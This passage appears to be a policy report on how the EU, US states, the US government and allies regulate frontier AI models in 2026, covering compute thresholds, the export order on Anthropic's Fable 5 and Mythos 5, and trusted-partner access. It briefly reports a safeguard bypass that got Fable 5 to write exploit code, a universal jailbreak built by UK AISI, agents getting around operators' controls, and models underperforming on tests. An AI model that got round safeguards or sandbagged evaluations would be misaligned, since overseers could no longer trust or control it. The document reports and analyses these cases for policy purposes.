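The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

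Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Commission sent developers legally binding requests for information. Some of these concerned security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent other requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

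The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and developers of models already on sale at that point have until August 2027 to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment's new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and medical devices.

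### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It requires federal agencies to develop a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the NSA decides how well a model must do on it to become a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary for developers, who can ask whether their model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which are organisations cleared for early use that the government helps to choose. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

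Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could have the model for considerably longer than a month before the public does. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Trump cancelled its signing in May, and PBS reports that he did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

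Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House completed the details of the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose them. They were still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

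Secrecy protects the test but makes the result harder to check for anyone who has to rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish the criteria and that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, check the assessments. This would make errors less likely without revealing the test, but an ally still could not tell whether the US threshold is stricter than its own unless the NSA shared it.

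The review is voluntary, but the government can put pressure on developers in other ways, such as the export-control directive it issued to Anthropic ten days after the order. Companies had begun to cooperate before the order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements. OpenAI even called for compulsory testing before release. It may well be sincere, but The Decoder notes that such a rule would also favour large, well-funded companies.

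FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI, the body that runs these tests, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its approach remains voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISSI helped write ten recommended practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. One of these practices is to notify the government, whereas in the EU developers are legally required to report serious incidents.

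### The US states and Congress

Because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the binding US rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later training that refines the model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

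California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack as costly as NotPetya would exceed that damage threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But California counts a cyber attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal gang that directed a model step by step could do the same damage without meeting the definition.

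New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state can stop a company from releasing a model. Illinois lawmakers have pressed for outside audits of developers' safety plans, which neither California nor New York requires.

The Trump administration wants to replace such laws with a single, lighter national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists its attempts so far, including an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. None is a statute. Congress has come closest with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations,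 and that it would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill's Democratic co-author is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign it. If the bill passes with its present threshold, the US federal threshold will match South Korea's,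 and the EU's will remain ten times lower.

### The other allies

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems at or above 10^26 FLOP that also meet criteria for how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people. The ministry can order a developer to correct a failing and fine one that ignores the order, although it has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. A fine of 30 million won would be minor for a large developer, so the order itself and the bad publicity would probably matter more.

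Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no computing threshold and imposes no fines. It expects companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and advise the companies involved. The United Kingdom's AISI is one of the best-equipped testing bodies of any ally, but it depends on agreements with developers and cannot require them to provide a model. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code from 2023. Australia's government considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and a new institute.

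### Estimating a model's training computation

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation that goes into a model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

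For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. It is only about a third of 10^26, so the frontier rules of California, New York and South Korea would not apply. The result would make no difference in the US federal review. The NSA could designate the model if it did well enough on the secret test, but the developer would not have to submit it. UK AISI could test the model with or without the developer's help, since anyone could download it, but the findings would not create any legal duty.

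When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a 2025 predecessor of Kimi K3, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters, the estimate is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every line. An official who mistakenly used the full trillion would get 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model far above the EU's line.

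| Model | Estimated training computation | Above the EU's line? | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2: 32 billion parameters in use, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

### Why lawmakers count computation anyway

Kimi K2 is a much better programmer than Llama 3.1 405B, although it took less than a tenth of the computation to train. Programming skill is a large part of what makes a model useful for cyber attacks, so the EU's presumption applies to the less worrying model. Engineers achieve such savings by improving the training data and methods, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25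 in a little over three years.

A model's ability also depends on how much computation people use to run it, as UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed. A well-funded attacker can pay for longer attempts, and the extra computation doesn't count towards the model's training total.

A fixed line also covers more and more ordinary models over time. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's line in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires it to adjust the line when technical progress makes this necessary, but the consolidated text of July still set the line at 10^25. A higher line would spare the 36 people in the evaluation unit from examining ordinary models, but even more models like Kimi K2 would fall below it. The EU could raise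 the line and designate capable smaller models one at a time, but that requires testing them.

Despite these faults, a computation threshold has practical advantages over a test of ability. A developer can plan for the rules before training begins, and a regulator can check the developer's figure against records of chips and electricity. A model may perform below its ability in a test, but that would not change the amount of computation used to train it. Universities and small companies can usually tell immediately that the rules do not apply to them. Two governments that apply the formula to the same records will get nearly the same answer, whereas two institutes that test the same model may not.

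Computation is most useful for deciding which models to examine first. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and none of the laws in the table uses it alone for that purpose.

### The same evidence, opposite decisions

Suppose two governments agree completely about what a model can do. Each has to weigh the expected harm of releasing it against the benefit, and it might restrict the model when

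p × L × (1 − d) > B

Here p is the chance in a given year that attackers use the model for a major attack, L is the loss the attack would cause if nothing stopped it, and d is the share of that loss the country's defences prevent. B is the yearly benefit of release, which the government uses as its risk limit.

If p = 2%, L = €100 billion and B = €1.5 billion, a government with no effective defences (d = 0) expects to lose €2 billion a year, so it restricts the model. A government whose defences prevent half the loss (d = 0.5) expects to lose €1 billion, so it allows the release. With these figures, the decision changes at d = 0.25. Faster patching in the weaker country might bring the two governments closer to agreement.

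In practice nobody knows p. If experts can only place it between 1% and 4%, the better-defended government will still allow the release if it uses the midpoint, 2.5%, because the expected loss is then €1.25 billion. If it plans for the worst case, the expected loss is €2 billion and it restricts the model. Two equally well-defended governments can therefore reach opposite decisions because one is more cautious. They may also disagree about B, since the developer's home country gains jobs, tax revenue and influence that its allies do not.

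The inequality also overstates a restriction's benefit if a government counts harm that its own restriction would not prevent. If the poorly defended country bans the model but attackers can still use it from elsewhere, the yearly chance of an attack might fall only from 2% to 1.8%. The ban would then save an expected €0.2 billion and cost €1.5 billion. A country in this position has good reason to want a limit, but little reason to impose one alone. It needs either the developer's home government to act or a market large enough that the developer would change its plans worldwide. The EU may have such a market, but few other allies do.

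A more serious objection is that each government leaves out the harm to its allies. The better-defended country allows the release because its benefit of €1.5 billion exceeds its own expected loss of €1 billion. But its ally, which has no effective defences, expects to lose another €2 billion. If the ally cannot use the model, the two countries together expect to lose €3 billion for a benefit of €1.5 billion.

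A government that ignores the effects on its allies can also restrict a model too much. If the ally can use the model and also gains €1.5 billion, the joint benefit rises to €3 billion, which equals the joint loss. If the ally's defenders then use the model to find and fix flaws, and prevent a quarter of the ally's loss, the joint loss falls to €2.5 billion and release becomes worthwhile. A government that restricted the model to protect itself would deny its ally this benefit. To account for both the losses and the benefits to its members, an alliance has to decide on access and limits together.

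### How governments defend their positions

The European case for binding rules is that a developer earns the revenue from a model while hospitals and town councils bear much of the loss. Voluntary promises also weaken when a competitor is about to release something better, whereas a law applies to every company that sells in the EU, including unwilling ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also argues that regulation creates the trust that innovation depends on. She has promised to keep enforcing the rules and to seek an international agreement despite US resistance. The newsletter also covers criticism within Europe that enforcement is too slow and short of resources. That criticism is hard to dismiss because so few people supervise an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

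US officials start from the fact that American companies lead the field and Chinese companies are close behind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a partnership with industry and contrasts it with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". A delay does real harm if it keeps a useful defensive tool from a rural hospital or leads customers to choose a Chinese model with weaker safeguards. The NSA can also update a secret test in days, while the EU has kept the same numerical threshold since it wrote the law. The US approach is difficult for allies because the most important decisions come case by case. A company can decline the review, and the government can intervene suddenly under a different law, so allies have no public rule for predicting either.

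The United Kingdom's approach relies on knowing more about AI models than others do. UK AISI can replace a test as soon as models become too capable for it, and developers may be more open with an evaluator that cannot fine them. This approach has let the institute test several leading models before or soon after release, but the companies wanted those tests. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse, and a minister who received a bad result would have to persuade the company to act or ask the US government to do so.

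Japan expects countries to keep different laws but wants their technical work to be compatible. It led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced the voluntary code for developers in 2023, and its institute takes part in the International Network's joint tests. This is probably the easiest approach for allies to agree on, because no parliament has to adopt another country's line and a developer can prepare one set of evidence for several governments. It suits countries whose defences and risk limits are similar. Where these differ as much as in the example above, the poorly defended country would still be exposed to a model its ally had released, however good the shared evidence about it.

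## Who may use a restricted model: the US order of June 2026 and the trusted-partner idea

An ally with no say over whether a US company releases a model may still benefit if its own defenders can use the model. But the US Commerce Department can withdraw that access quickly, as it did in June 2026, when it barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models for two weeks. The ban included staff at allied organisations that Anthropic had only just invited to search their own software for flaws.

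### How an export control reaches an online service

Legislators designed export controls for things that cross a border, such as a machine tool, a chip or a file of drawings. A frontier model's weights, the trained parameters that make up the working model, usually stay on servers in the United States. A customer in Lisbon can send a question over the internet and get an answer back. Reddie explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the customer gets access to a capability without the technology leaving the country.

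Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has also made an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A lab that gives a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of controlled weights has therefore exported them to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule, so two colleagues can have different rights to the same file.

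It is much less clear that a customer who only types questions receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for the idea in existing rules. The customer never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

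The government's best reply would be to point to distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. The comparison addresses the legal point better than the practical one. If distillation recovers much of a model's skill at low cost, access does leak technology, and Congress might reasonably want a rule about it.

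Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but never one nearly this broad. One provision in the letter restricts exports that support military intelligence in ten countries, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) lists as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. None of these is a US ally, but the order applied just as much to a Japanese power company. The other provision, which covers temporary controls on emerging technology, is broader.

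Members of Congress asked for the criteria. A letter of 18 June from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) included a question about who in the administration decides whether access can resume. At a hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). There was therefore no formal stage at which another agency, such as the State Department, could have objected that the order would hurt allies.

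A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that using a model over the internet is not an export. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it for defensive work.

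The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded an individual licence for each export and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American defenders.

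On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said there were more than 100, all American. The new letter also covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

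| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Foreign partners were still waiting in July to regain access to Mythos 5, although Commerce no longer required a licence for it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. An informal arrangement like this can be harder for an ally to deal with than the order was, because a foreign organisation has no formal way to apply for access, as it would with a licence.

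### The reported bypass

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, for one flaw, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

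Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce the same attack code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could use other models to get anything the order kept from them.

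Anthropic was judging its own product, and Amazon's report is not public, but Anthropic's view has some outside support. Anthropic says CAISI examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, a security researcher who claims to have seen Amazon's report did not consider the method a real bypass.

The government still had reason to worry about what else might get through. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably one day find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, and UK AISI had needed only six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5. But banning foreigners was an odd remedy, because a bypass works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad. The risk of a bypass also has little bearing on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and was available only to selected partners.

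The scope of the order makes more sense if officials were thinking of China. *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions reports that officials objected to a South Korean Glasswing partner, SK Telecom, because of alleged Chinese ties. Heise online reports that the US government has also accused Anthropic of letting China access Mythos. Both are allegations, and even if the one about SK Telecom were true, Commerce could have named that company in its letter, as it does with chip buyers.

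The repair made Fable 5 less useful to defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. It stops the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers at a Rotterdam hospital, who have Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, got back a tool that was slightly worse for checking their own software.

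### What allied defenders lost

The usual figures for Project Glasswing overstate how many allied organisations the order affected. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, describes roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 new ones based in more than 15 countries. The 150 include American organisations, and Anthropic gave no breakdown. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it could start, so some may not have had access when the order came on 12 June.

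TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India and Switzerland are allies in the sense used here. The new partners included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

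The loss was also partial, because the order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, which the first partners had been using since April. Several companies told Bloomberg in late June that they still had access to it, though the only two to confirm this officially, Dragos and Cisco, are American. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to the same reporting in heise online. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June. The EU had the offer for only a few days.

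It is harder to show that the order delayed particular repairs. Axios wrote that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities but gave no examples. One rough measure of the harm is how much of Glasswing's intended head start was lost. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The order was in force for 18 days, or between 5% and 10% of that time, and foreign partners waited longer.

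The delay in fixing flaws may have been shorter than the delay in finding them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is checking, disclosing and repairing the many flaws its model finds, so a partner with a backlog could keep working for a few weeks without the model, but a water company that joined in June would have had no backlog to work on.

### The talks at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, on 15 June, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked with US officials, mainly Lutnick, about a scheme that would let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced US models. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, adds that the partners could be countries or companies.

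If the United States trusted a country, that country's government could decide which of its hospitals and banks needed the model most, and would have to answer for them. If the United States trusted only companies, its officials would have to examine each one. They would probably start with large firms they already knew, and might never get to a provincial water company.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy US AI that might be shut off at any moment. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he expected progress in the coming weeks. Taken literally, his argument is too strong, because allied governments reacted to the shutdown by asking for more access, which suggests that they had no good substitute. But it is more convincing for uses that are hard to reverse. A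 power company can try a model for a month at little risk. If it builds its network monitoring around the model, an order on a Friday evening could leave it unable to monitor its network by Saturday, so it would want a second supplier or would prefer its government to pay for sovereign AI.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a milder version of the case. She said European use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected, and she praised US efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. The US promised little in public. A White House official spoke of "an open line of communication with our allies" and a continuing commitment to deal with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

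The leaders' joint statement assigned officials to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The access scheme was still under discussion when the leaders left, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. It is unclear what happened to the scheme afterwards, or when Glasswing's foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. On 2 July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would regain its access. Unnamed sources in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) said that some Indian agencies and companies had recently received Mythos through Glasswing, but did not say whether this was before or after the order. The San Francisco Declaration of November did not settle the question of access.

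### OpenAI's staged releases and the British institute

The White House dealt with OpenAI more gently. In June it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Because the limit came before the release, no customer lost a service it already relied on. An ally would still have had trouble predicting the outcome, since officials decided which partners to approve.

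OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group, much as Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. This approach restricts what most people can do with a model regardless of nationality, so a bank in Madrid gets the same general-purpose product as one in Chicago. The small group matters more for defence, and it is unclear how many organisations outside the United States belonged to it for either OpenAI model. UK AISI did test Astra, but measuring a model's abilities is different from using it to repair the country's networks.

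UK AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. But in September 2026, despite the US-UK testing agreement of 2024, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had judged them secure, Bloomberg reported. Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos with the institute and gave it no explanation.

The administration reversed this in October. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed the Telegraph's report on 11 October, without comment from the White House or the companies. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives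 together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Most allies would have less to bargain with than the United Kingdom, which has the best-funded testing institute of any government and belongs to the Five Eyes.

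### How many allies to admit

The case for a short list is that every additional user is another way in for an attacker. Suppose that each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker take over its account. The chance that this happens to at least one of *n* organisations is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

which is 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. The danger is not purely hypothetical, since reports of unauthorised access to Mythos appeared soon after its introduction. An intruder could use the account to find flaws, or could collect answers for distillation.

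This is a smaller danger than theft of the weights, however. Partners who use a model over the internet never hold a copy, so admitting 150 more of them creates no new copies to steal. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests and close an account within minutes. A thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely, without safeguards or monitoring. The best protection against theft is good security at the developer, whoever its customers are.

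A long list would let more organisations find and fix their own flaws. Access for a few American companies already provides much of the benefit, because Apple, Google and Microsoft are Glasswing partners and a fix in their products protects everyone who installs it. But every country also depends on software that is little used elsewhere, such as tax programs and hospital record systems. The maker of the accounting program that spread NotPetya would be an unlikely choice for a list of 100 American organisations, even though the damage reached the United States.

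An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off for a single applicant. A European company maintains hospital software that has a 2% chance per year of suffering an attack that would cost €1 billion. With access to the model, the company finds enough flaws to cut that chance to 1.5%, which saves an expected €5 million a year. But there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker takes over the company's account and does €200 million of damage, an expected loss of €1 million. Admitting the company is clearly worthwhile, and would remain so until the damage from a hijacked account reached €1 billion.

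The US government may see it differently. If only a tenth of the savings go to Americans, they gain €0.5 million a year. If they also bear all the damage from a hijacked account, they lose €1 million, and an official who counts only American interests will refuse. Allies could change that calculation by, for example, paying for the company's security checks, accepting liability for misuse, or promptly sharing the flaws it finds in software that Americans also use.

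A short list of approved users also offers protection only for a limited time. Chatham House argues that restrictions will not fully prevent such abilities from spreading, and that shutting out allied defenders and institutes weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. If other developers have comparable models within a year, possibly without safeguards, as Anthropic forecasts, an organisation still off the list by then will face attackers using such models before it has used one to check its own systems. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, too many for any government to vet one by one.

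On balance, the evidence favours giving allies wider access to hosted models, with eligibility decided by organisation rather than nationality. Commerce moved in this direction on 26 June, when it cleared the foreign employees of approved organisations, and Anthropic already requires its partners to meet security standards. A Dutch grid operator with good account security poses less risk than a lax American one. The argument is weaker for organisations with poor security, which are often the ones that most need help. It may be safer for a national cyber agency to run the model for them and pass on the results.

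Macron's concern about sudden withdrawal needs a separate answer, because a partner can pass every security check and still lose access overnight. The US government could promise to suspend only the account or partner that causes concern, and to give others a fixed period of notice except in an emergency. In most cases this would be a small concession, though the government would have to give up some of the freedom that Lutnick reserved in his letter.

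## How industrial policy pulls allies apart, and where it brings them together

Governments rarely consider only security when they decide who may use advanced AI. The US Commerce Department, which cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, is also responsible for selling American technology abroad. The allied ministers who wanted access restored are spending public money on rivals to the same models. Such interests affect security policy when a government softens a limit to spare its own companies, writes a security rule that favours them, or tries not to depend on an ally's technology. There are documented cases of all three, although it is usually easier to show whom a policy helped than why officials chose it.

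### Selling American AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages. Each package combines chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications from a group of companies, and the US government can support its sale to foreign buyers with loans and diplomacy. The order presents this partly as a security measure, since a ministry that buys the American package does not buy a Chinese one. The packages may also make defence simpler, because one fix from the supplier can reach every buyer. But the buyer depends on one foreign government for every layer, so a sudden export restriction could cut off its access to much more than a model.

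Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, has a broader aim. VOA reports that the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to put pressure on other countries. At the group's Washington summit in June 2026, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands were among nine new signatories, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, announced Pax Pass, a system that will check the cargo records of AI equipment shipments and speed up trusted ones, starting in Panama. He also announced an advanced manufacturing training scheme with Stanford University, and described a planned economic zone in the Philippines as the first of a network of manufacturing hubs.

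It is harder to tell how much of this exists yet. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and it later offered up to $50 million for the cargo system. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish by 17 November that the department had spent any of the fund or chosen a company for the Panama project. The outlet is little known, and it notes that failing to find an award in public records does not prove that none exists. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) describes large protests against the Philippine hub, which would cover about 3,000 football fields.

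The definition of "sensitive technologies" in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November covers economic as well as military harm. It includes technologies that would give hostile actors "undue economic leverage over the participants". A government could therefore invoke it to protect a frontier model's weights from theft or to protect a chip maker's market. Because the United States is not a hostile actor, an ally that it cuts off from a model has no claim under the definition. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but provide no way to obtain it.

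The declaration comes closer to cyber defence in its definition of critical infrastructure, which includes ports, energy systems, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. The NotPetya attack on Maersk's shipping operations would fit that definition. The State Department's covering note, reproduced by Tulsa Today, proposes working groups on five subjects: policies that encourage innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and AI security and resilience. None has the stated task of setting the capability threshold that the declaration lacks. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, mentions talks about what the groups could deliver within six months and about protecting models from attack. The group on security and resilience could agree on how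 developers should protect model weights, which would help even governments that disagree about when to restrict a model.

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission did not sign the declaration on 15 November. Helberg expected them to sign the following week, according to the Financial Times report relayed by A News, but by early December there was no public confirmation that any had. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* explains that the Commission had reservations about the vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. The declaration is not binding and assigns no money or production to anyone, so signing would place little burden on the EU at first. That burden could grow if the working groups interpret "sensitive technologies" broadly and Washington then expects Europe to restrict its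 own exports without promising access in return.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the day after the signing, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, filed a new rule on advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best US chips have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will sell more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

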